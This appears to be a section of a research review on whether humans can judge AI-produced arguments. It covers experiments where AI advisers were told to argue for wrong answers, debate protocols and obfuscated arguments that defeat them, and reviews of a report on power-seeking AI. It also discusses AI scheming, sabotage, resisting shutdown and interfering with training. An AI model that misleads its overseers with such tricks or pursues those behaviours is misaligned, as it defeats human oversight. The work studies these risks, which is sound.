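A newer experiment tested whether people can tell true claims from false ones when they can question the AI system. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had psychology students answer 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. The students then discussed five of these with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. The researchers had told the model to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong.

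For the last discussion, the researchers chose a question the student had been unsure about, and the adviser always disagreed with the student's answer. In the first experiment, students adopted the adviser's answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong. Their accuracy on these questions was 51% before the conversation and 47% after, but their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

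The students in Paris who had solved the bat-and-ball problem never switched to a wrong answer, but they already knew the right one. Jones's students were close to guessing. Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that true arguments were more persuasive than false ones only when people had been very confident in their original answer. This is discouraging for reviewers of new research, who often have no answer of their own.

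Students who learned the right answer after each conversation came to trust an adviser that was always right far more than one that was always wrong (67% against 21%). Without feedback, the always-wrong adviser was no less persuasive than the always-right one (48% against 38%). Even students who got feedback and knew their adviser was often wrong couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or had been told to mislead them. Someone reviewing a safety argument usually gets no such feedback until the system is in use.

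### Adding an opponent

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way to help human judges. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and try to expose each other's mistakes, and a person decides who won. The developers reward the winner, which should teach the systems to tell the truth if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

The main experiments with human judges used hard questions about science-fiction stories of several thousand words. The first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), used arguments written by people. It gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers. Some saw only the story, some also saw short extracts supporting each answer, and some saw the story, the extracts and an argument for each answer. The workers did best with extracts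 and no arguments.

The arguments in the first study didn't respond to each other, so the researchers added rebuttals in a second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They also gave judges up to five minutes. Judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the extracts alone and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that could be due to chance.

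Two later studies had better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), most debaters came from New York University's debate team. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters were AI models. Both studies compared debate with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

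| Experiment | Who argued | What the judge saw of the story | No arguments | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | Hired writers | All of it, for up to five minutes | 75% | Not tested | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly student debaters | Quotes the debaters chose | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotes the debaters chose | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
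| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Quotes the debaters chose | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The results most likely differ because the judges had different access to the text. Parrish's judges could look up the answer themselves, and even those without arguments had the most useful extracts, so the arguments had little to add. The judges in the later studies knew only what the debaters told them about the story, so the arguments and quotes were bound to help. Khan's comparison of 88% with 60% can't separate the benefit of reading good arguments from that of reading parts of the story.

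The comparison with a single adviser is fairer, because those judges also saw quotes. A single adviser can leave out evidence against its answer. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the wrong verdicts with a human adviser, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from the adviser. In a debate, an opponent has a reason to bring up that evidence, so debate is a promising remedy for omissions that reviewers find hard to notice.

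GPT-4's lack of skill as a debater may explain why it gained nothing from debate in 2023. It gave fewer useful quotes than the students and defended wrong answers badly. When it was the only adviser and argued for a wrong answer, judges rejected that answer 87% of the time, while human advisers fooled their judges in 40% of such cases. Khan's debaters were better partly because the researchers generated 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. In separate tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, whereas more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. This is the best evidence that an opponent can counteract the effects of training for approval.

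All these questions had an answer key, and the judges mainly lacked access to the text rather than the expertise to understand it. The debaters' quotes were verified, so a judge could be sure that a quoted sentence was in the story. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. Reviewers of a safety argument may have every document and still not know what the evidence implies, and verifying quotes would not tell them.

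### Contested claims and detective stories

Judges in the reading studies had no stake in the answers. But for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged claims about the disease before and after questioning either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser that was wrong about half the time.

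Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and both groups gained about seven points. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges ended up agreeing with the adviser 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. When the adviser argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge gave up that answer about half the time.

The paper's abstract gives larger figures, including a 15.2-point improvement for people with mainstream views. That is the difference between their final accuracy after debate and after talking to a single adviser. About half of it arose because the single adviser lowered their accuracy.

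The public disagreed about these claims, but the published research was clear enough for fact-checkers to mark each one true or false. Both debaters could cite scientific papers. Debate therefore helped people accept answers that experts already had, and it might not help as much when experts disagree.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had 369 people read AI debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as a logical fallacy, needless jargon or sheer length. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit.

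The order of speaking seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so overall they did little better than guessing. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so some of the difference may be because the culprit was easier to spot in two of them.

The size of the tricks' effect is also hard to generalise. The researchers told the AI models to use the tricks, and kept only the debates in which the trick had changed at least one AI judge's mind. But a model trained on thousands of verdicts might find better tricks than the four the researchers chose.

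Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The judges who cited it may have been more careful in general, but it would be easy to test whether telling judges to look for such evidence improves their accuracy.

### Whether the exchange itself helps

Mercier expects people to judge arguments best when they argue back and forth and share an interest in the truth. Debate provides the back-and-forth but not the shared interest, since each debater argues only to win.

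There is little evidence so far that the back-and-forth itself helps judges. Rebuttals made no difference in Parrish's second study. Khan's judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges did as well after one round of debate as after two.

Michael and colleagues found one hint in the other direction. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could reply. But we can't tell whether stopping early caused these errors without knowing how often judges who stopped that early were right.

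Most of the benefit of debate may come from having an informed opponent look for what the first speaker left out, because a judge who hasn't read the story may not know what to ask. This fits Mercier and Sperber's idea that people divide the labour of reasoning when each argues one side. It would also mean that debate works only if the opponent can find the flaw in the first speaker's argument.

### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

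In 2020 Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described, in *Debate update*, a kind of argument that defeats this hope. They had been running debates between people about physics problems and changing the rules whenever the dishonest side found a way to cheat. For instance, they let debaters cross-examine each other to deal with ambiguous claims. But they found no remedy for what they call *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments that both debaters know to be wrong, although neither can say which step is at fault.

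Their simplest example is about prime numbers. Suppose, to take a small number, that the debaters disagree about whether 8,051 is prime. Quick tests show that it isn't without finding a number that divides it, so both debaters know the truth but neither knows a factor.

1. The dishonest debater says that 8,051 is prime because no number from 2 to 45 divides it and no number from 46 to 89 does. That would be enough, since a number that isn't prime always has a factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 90.
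2. The honest debater knows that one of these two claims is false, but not which. She guesses and challenges the first.
3. Her opponent splits it again, into the numbers from 2 to 23 and those from 24 to 45. She picks one of these, and so on.
4. The judge finally checks a claim small enough to test, such as that neither 30 nor 31 divides 8,051. It is true. The factor was 83, in the half that she didn't challenge at the start.

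The judge could try all 88 candidate factors of 8,051. Barnes and Christiano's own example uses a 617-digit number, which has far too many candidates to try.

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about an honest argument. If his opponent proves that the quick test is reliable, he can say that the proof must contain a mistake, though he doesn't know where. The judge then has two long arguments, each with a critic who can't point to a flaw, and every step she checks in either one seems fine.

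Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long. The honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so her failure to find one means little. But in the physics debates, they built obfuscated arguments that had no such giveaway. To defend a wrong answer, a debater picks a relevant claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true anyway. He assumes it is true and repeats the process. After ten such claims, about five will be false, and he can use them to support almost anything without knowing which are false.

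They conclude that a judge can trust a long argument only if checking random steps would probably expose a flaw, or if the argument's conclusion could still hold despite several flaws. If one step in a thousand is wrong and the judge checks 20 at random, she has a 2% chance of finding it.

Honest experts are often justifiably confident of something because of long experience, but couldn't write out an argument for it that an outsider could check step by step. Barnes and Christiano give examples of obfuscated arguments but don't count how often judges fell for them, so it is unclear how often this would happen in practice.

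### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes debate rules under which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw in the other side's argument. One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach a question narrow enough for a person to answer.

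Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator can give each part a 90% chance of being true while still maintaining that one of the ten is false. The prover earns points by showing that an estimate is wrong and in which direction, but it will probably pick a true part, where the estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If it hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, so the obfuscated argument earns the prover almost nothing.

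The researchers prove that the estimator can always do this without using much more computing power than the prover. But an honest prover can win only if she can answer every smaller question correctly and her argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number.

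For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and someone concludes that most studies support it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, so ρ is 4. For a single chain of 50 steps that must all hold, ρ is 50. If each step has a 2% chance of being wrong, then in the worst case the conclusion is certainly wrong.

The rules favour rejecting an unstable argument, even if it is sound. That is the safer mistake, but it could exclude much useful research. An assessment can also look stable when it isn't. In Bowkis and colleagues' example, the ten papers share a theory, so a small doubt about that theory casts doubt on the whole assessment.

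Brown-Cohen and colleagues support their protocol with mathematical proofs and suggest how to test it, but report no experiments with human judges. They also assume in the proofs that people answer the final, narrow questions correctly. The tricks that worked on readers of detective stories are a reason to test that assumption.

The main theorem was wrong in an earlier version of the paper. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now co-authors. Like Gödel's argument for the existence of God, the earlier version had a problem in a definition, that of stability.

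## Alignment theory, where no ground truth is available

Alignment researchers were judging one another's long arguments well before AI systems could write them. Two of these arguments have a good public record: a report on power-seeking AI with six numbered premises, and a claim about rational agents that depends on a premise many readers overlooked. Neither has a known correct verdict, so nobody can calculate how often readers caught errors. The record does show where readers disagreed and how long a doubtful premise went largely unchallenged.

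### Twelve reviews of a six-premise argument

In 2021 Carlsmith, who then worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report titled *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* He estimated the risk that AI systems would take power from humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. He divided the question into six premises and estimated how likely each one was if the earlier ones were true:

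1. **Timelines.** It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for them.
2. **Incentives.** People have strong incentives to build such systems.
3. **Difficulty.** Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but still look attractive to use, are much easier to build than systems that wouldn't.
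4. **Failures.** Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause enormous damage, say over $1 trillion.
5. **Disempowerment.** The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe.** That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith multiplied his six probabilities and got about 5%. Open Philanthropy asked outside readers for their own figures, and Carlsmith published 12 of the responses in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* The instructions, in Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), allowed short answers, so some of the figures may be quick estimates.

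| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Difficulty | Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three together | – | – | Over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
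| **Carlsmith** | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Over 99% | 50% | – | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | Below 0.001% |
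| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| 21 superforecasters working alone (median) | 67.5% | 85% | 50% | 30% | 13.5% | 76.5% | 0.3% |
| Superforecasters after discussion (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

The highest overall estimate is almost four million times the lowest. Even without the two lowest reviewers, the estimates range from 0.4% to over 77%.

Wallace and the anonymous engineer both put the risk at 2%, but they agreed about little else, which their final estimates alone don't show. Wallace doubted that anyone would be able to build such systems by 2070, but thought damaging failures were almost certain if the first three premises held. The engineer thought the opposite on both points.

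### Disagreement about a step and disagreement about priors

Some of these differences come from one or two premises. If Wallace had given the Timelines premise Carlsmith's 65%, his overall estimate would have been about 11%. The engineer's overall estimate would have been about 15% with 65% for the Failures premise. Thorstad's low estimate comes mostly from two premises, Difficulty and Disempowerment. With Carlsmith's figures for those two, it would have been 0.7%, roughly 30,000 times his actual estimate. An author can respond to this kind of disagreement because it is clear which part of the argument needs more work.

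Five reviewers differed from Carlsmith in only one direction. Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland never went below his figures, and Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel never went above them. The other seven were above him on some premises and below him on others, as one would expect if they judged each premise separately. The five probably brought a general outlook, or prior, to the report. But the premises are also connected. Someone who expects powerful AI soon has good reason to think people will have less time to correct its failures.

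In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares called the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* clear, extensive and well-reasoned, but thought its 5% risk estimate was much too low. His own estimate was 15 times as high. He objected on the basis of his general outlook. A 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to him far too confident given what the world is like.

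Soares and Kokotajlo also worried about the format. Suppose an author lists six things that must all happen for a disaster, and a reader gives each an 80% chance. The risk comes to 26%. If the author had instead listed six things that must all go right to *avoid* a disaster, the same reader might also give each an 80% chance, making the risk 74%. Critics use the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for reaching a misleadingly low figure by splitting a claim into many steps. In the discussion of the *Draft report*, Carlsmith answered that not splitting a claim can hide how many things have to happen. He added an appendix with fewer premises, some of them stated the other way round.

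The superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting competitions, reviewed the report in 2022, first alone and then in discussion on a shared platform. They ended up giving each of the first three premises a higher probability than Carlsmith did, and these multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. Their probabilities for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%, so they objected mainly to the second half of the argument.

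Some reviewers' overall risk estimates are higher than their probabilities for the premises imply. One superforecaster's probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 0.007%, but that person put the overall risk at 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, compared with an overall estimate of 15%, and Kokotajlo's multiply to 44%, compared with 65%. These reviewers may have been counting other routes to catastrophe, although Carlsmith thought those would add only a percentage point or two. Or they may have judged the conclusion directly, as people did with the believable syllogisms.

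By his own account, Carlsmith also changed his view only somewhat in response to the superforecasters' figures, partly because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him. By then he had raised his own estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report.

### An argument about rational agents

Carlsmith's readers could at least see the premises they disputed. For about 15 years, many writers on AI safety relied on an argument with a premise they didn't mention. It concerns expected utility. An agent maximises expected utility if someone could score every outcome so that the agent always picks the option with the highest average score, weighted by probability. The argument has three steps:

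1. An agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a *dominated strategy*, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility.

Writers often added that such systems would probably seek resources and resist being shut down. They called the mathematical results behind the first step "coherence theorems".

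The usual illustration of that step is a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose a woman with a cup of tea prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. She pays a penny to swap her tea for cocoa, another to swap the cocoa for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for tea. She has her tea back and is three pennies poorer.

This is a good reason not to have circular preferences. But an expected utility maximiser also needs *completeness*, which means that for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If someone is exactly indifferent, any small improvement to one option will make them prefer it. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone torn between a job at a hospital and a job at a school may still be torn after the hospital offers a $1,000 bonus.

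No scores can represent her preferences. She has no preference between the school job and the hospital job, with or without the bonus, so all three would need the same score. But she prefers the hospital job with the bonus to the same job without it, so those two would need different scores.

A money pump against her would work like this:

1. She has the hospital job with the bonus, and someone offers her the school job instead. She prefers neither, so she might switch.
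2. Someone then offers her the hospital job without the bonus. Again she prefers neither, so she might switch.

The job seeker would end up with a worse version of her original job, even if she knew about both offers in advance. But nothing compels her to make both switches, unlike the tea drinker, whose preferences lead her to make every trade.

As Elliott Thornley pointed out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), she can protect herself by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the hospital job with the bonus, she would keep the school job. This policy never requires her to act against her preferences. Thornley proves that the policy works in general if an agent knows which trades are coming, can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones, and has strict preferences that don't conflict with one another.

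Thornley then checked the theorems that AI safety writers had cited and found that none of them establishes the first step of the argument. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, has completeness as one of its four assumptions and does not involve dominated strategies. Another, the complete class theorem, is about dominated strategies but applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete.

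### How long the premise went unnoticed

Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, who tried to derive expected utility maximisation from the absence of vulnerabilities but left out the premise of completeness. Outside AI safety, economists had questioned that premise since at least the 1960s, and the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the two-switch money pump in 1997.

Within AI safety, Rohin Shah criticised the argument in 2018, mainly for a different reason. Any behaviour maximises *some* utility function if the function can score whole histories of the world. For example, a robot that spins in circles for ever maximises a function that assigns 1 to that history and 0 to every other. So even a valid theorem would not imply that an AI system pursues goals in any worrying sense.

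In 2019, 12 years after Omohundro's paper, Wentworth came closer to the missing premise. He described an agent that refuses to swap mushroom pizza for anchovy, or anchovy for mushroom, and noted that this agent isn't necessarily exploitable, even though no utility function over toppings describes it. But Thornley wrote in 2023 that nobody seemed to have challenged the first step, so Wentworth's example had not settled the matter for other readers.

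Anyone could have found the gap by looking up the theorems, as Thornley did. Perhaps few people looked them up because they trusted the authors, as Voevodsky thought happens in mathematics. Thornley also had a practical reason to look closely, because he had entered a competition with a proposal to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that let people shut them down, and he hoped to exploit the argument's missing premise.

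### Replies to the criticism

Wentworth no longer defends his 2019 view. In *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), he credits Soares with persuading him that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies. In his example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a swap of toppings. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John blocks any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can stay stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni.

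The two could do better with an agreement. John promises to allow swaps from mushroom to anchovy with some probability, and David does the same for swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. If they choose the right probabilities, they end up with anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often, and mushroom less often. They now act as if they had complete preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to fill them in, though they say the argument is intuitive and still needs a rigorous version. The agreement might fail if John and David expected different offers.

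This does not show that Thornley's policy fails, because his proof covers agents who know every offer in advance, and John and David face random offers. One of his critics raised a different objection, asking how a policy of always keeping the school job differs from *preferring* it to the hospital job without the bonus. If there is no difference, the policy creates a preference between the two jobs that the agent was supposed to lack. No theorem can settle this, because the question is what counts as a preference.

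Shah and Thornley came closer to agreement in their exchange under the post. Shah said he had already made the same point without naming completeness, and he offered a small theorem of his own to show that some coherence theorems exist. Thornley replied that the theorem ruled out only circular preferences. After several rounds, Shah accepted that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense and said they seemed to agree on the facts. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or just left an assumption out of an informal summary.

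That is roughly how Mercier expects reasoning to work, with two people answering each other's objections and at least partly converging. But they agreed about the mathematics, and the wider argument for worrying about AI goals remains open. Shah thinks there are plausible reasons, independent of these theorems, to expect goal-directed AI. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker link, in which coherence creates a pressure towards pursuing goals. A conclusion can be true even if a popular argument for it has a gap, as with Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem.

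### Carlsmith's case for automating alignment research

Carlsmith thinks people can judge some alignment research much better than they judge arguments like these. In his 2025 essay on automating alignment research, he sorts it by how people can check it. They can check some of it by tracking a number, such as how often a model cheats. They can check work that resembles ordinary science by running further experiments or using formal methods. That leaves conceptual research, which he compares with philosophy and futurism. He thinks humanity has a fairly strong record in ordinary science but a weak one on conceptual questions, because disagreement about them is widespread and persistent.

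He aims to develop AI systems that safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do this mainly through experimental work, without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. AI systems could then run huge numbers of experiments on ways to evaluate conceptual work. For instance, researchers could train a system on easy problems and test it on harder ones whose answers they know. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on problems too hard for them to check.

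He also hopes commercial pressure will help. Companies want AI systems to do biology, engineering and business strategy, so they have good reasons to improve how people evaluate such work.

Forum readers raised several objections:

- **Ordinary science needs conceptual thinking too.** One commenter had found two contradictory figures for how quickly nerve cells reabsorb certain chemicals, about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers. The commenter thought one team was measuring something else, an assumption its members might not have known they were making. Carlsmith agreed that scientists need such thoughts, but replied that once an AI system suggests the explanation, people can test it.
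- **Nobody can easily check that nothing is missing.** The same commenter said that if an AI system points out a gap in a paper, a person can usually confirm it. If the system reports no gaps, the person can't confirm that. Carlsmith replied that other fields face much the same difficulty, so it is no special reason to think alignment research is harder to automate.
- **Companies can often just wait for results.** A firm could give an AI system $100,000, tell it to make $1 billion, and reward it a year after it succeeds if lawyers find nothing wrong. The firm would not need to understand the system's strategy. So AI could transform the economy without anyone getting better at evaluating arguments.
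- **Research can look good without being good.** An AI system may learn what convinces people on the easy problems and do the same on the hard ones, where what convinces people and what is right come apart.

The objection about missing pieces is consistent with the planted-error studies. Carlsmith's reply seems correct but incomplete, because a difficulty that alignment shares with other fields can still do more harm in alignment, where people may not get the chance to learn from a failure. Carlsmith himself says that evaluation mistakes in other fields might matter less.

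### Errors without sabotage

Carlsmith also treats deliberate sabotage by AI systems as a separate danger. Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside and argue that the plan could fail even without it, because a single paper may contain an error that nobody catches, or people may combine correct papers in the wrong way.

They expect AI-written papers to contain errors that reviewers tend to miss or wouldn't think to look for, and they warn that AI systems may eventually rely on concepts that people cannot follow. Because the systems produce so much, reviewers will also be under pressure to read quickly.

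Even work that looks easy to check contains judgment calls. An AI agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds. Agents may also design the measures that other agents try to improve scores on. A flaw in such a measure affects every study that uses it.

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the problem of combining correct papers with an example in which ten papers each present evidence that the next AI agent is not scheming. Some invented numbers show how much a shared assumption could matter. Suppose a developer initially puts the chance of scheming at 50%, and each paper's results are twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%.

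Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong and all ten results are worthless. The chance of scheming is then about 5% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%), around 50 times the original 0.1%. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely lower it, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the theory is wrong. To lower it much, someone would have to test the theory or find evidence that doesn't depend on it.

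Readers can look for shared assumptions by comparing papers two at a time, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that this can miss some of them. If someone tosses two coins and records how each one lands and whether they match, any two of those three facts are unrelated, but together they determine the third. Papers can be linked in the same way. Links can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time.

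A developer could ask an AI agent to pick out the few papers that matter most. That would leave less evidence to combine, but the developer would be trusting the agent's judgment about which papers matter.

Carlsmith and his critics are closer than this may suggest. He accepts that a safety case is partly a conceptual project, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He thinks people may be able to do that for early systems without much new conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgment is least reliable when combining evidence in this way. Carlsmith's comparison with biology supports trusting individual experiments, but it gives less support for trusting a verdict, based on many experiments, about a system that nobody has used yet. The disputes over his own report suggest that people would disagree widely about such verdicts.

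### Test tasks with known answers

To test how well people and AI systems handle such work, Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of task with known answers. Researchers could choose questions that experts can judge easily but non-experts can't, and test whether a checking method helps non-experts reach the experts' verdict. Or they could take finished research projects whose results came out after an AI system's training data ends, have non-experts try to solve the same problems with the system's help, and compare their answers with the actual results.

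Another of their proposals resembles the planted-error studies. One team would have an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI assistance. Researchers could then record which errors each kind of review misses. Unlike the medical journals' experiments, this could include errors that involve several papers.

Another proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A separate agent would read only those studies and try to predict the original conclusions, and the condensed set would be scored on how accurate the predictions were. People would have less to read and fewer connections between papers to work out. However, the new studies could still repeat an assumption shared by all the originals, because the score measures only how well the original conclusions can be predicted.

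A test that relies on experts for the right answers can't detect a mistake that all the experts make, and hidden premises are often mistakes of that kind. A test that uses completed projects avoids this problem when an experiment or proof settled the answer, but it then covers only questions that people could settle. Good results on those questions would be encouraging, though someone would still have to judge whether they carry over to questions nobody can settle.

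### How demonstrable alignment theory is

Laughlin's four conditions for a demonstrable problem are useful for comparing alignment theory with the laboratory problems. The bookshop syllogism met these conditions fairly well.

Alignment researchers often lack shared concepts. Thornley and his critics agreed about the mathematics but not about what a preference is. One superforecaster gave two answers to every question about Carlsmith's report because "strategic awareness", Carlsmith's term for an AI system's understanding of power, could mean two things. Arguments would be even harder to judge if AI systems introduced new concepts.

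Readers had **enough information** to find the missing premise in the coherence argument, because the theorems were in print. They did not have enough to judge most of Carlsmith's six premises. Reasoning from the evidence available in 2021 could not show whether people would lose control of systems that did not yet exist.

Listeners can sometimes recognise the right answer in an alignment argument. Once Shah and Thornley had settled their terms, Shah could recognise that a theorem didn't support the claim people drew from it. But the superforecasters' arguments hardly moved Carlsmith. He also cites Yudkowsky's complaint that Yudkowsky and Christiano, two honest people, had argued about alignment for ten years without their audience working out who was right.

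**People who can demonstrate it.** This may be the hardest condition to meet. In a passage Thornley quotes, Yudkowsky defends the idea that advanced AI will maximise utility, but says others would have to do "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe" to understand it as he does. He may have an insight he can't put into words, or he may be mistaken, and his readers have no good way to tell.
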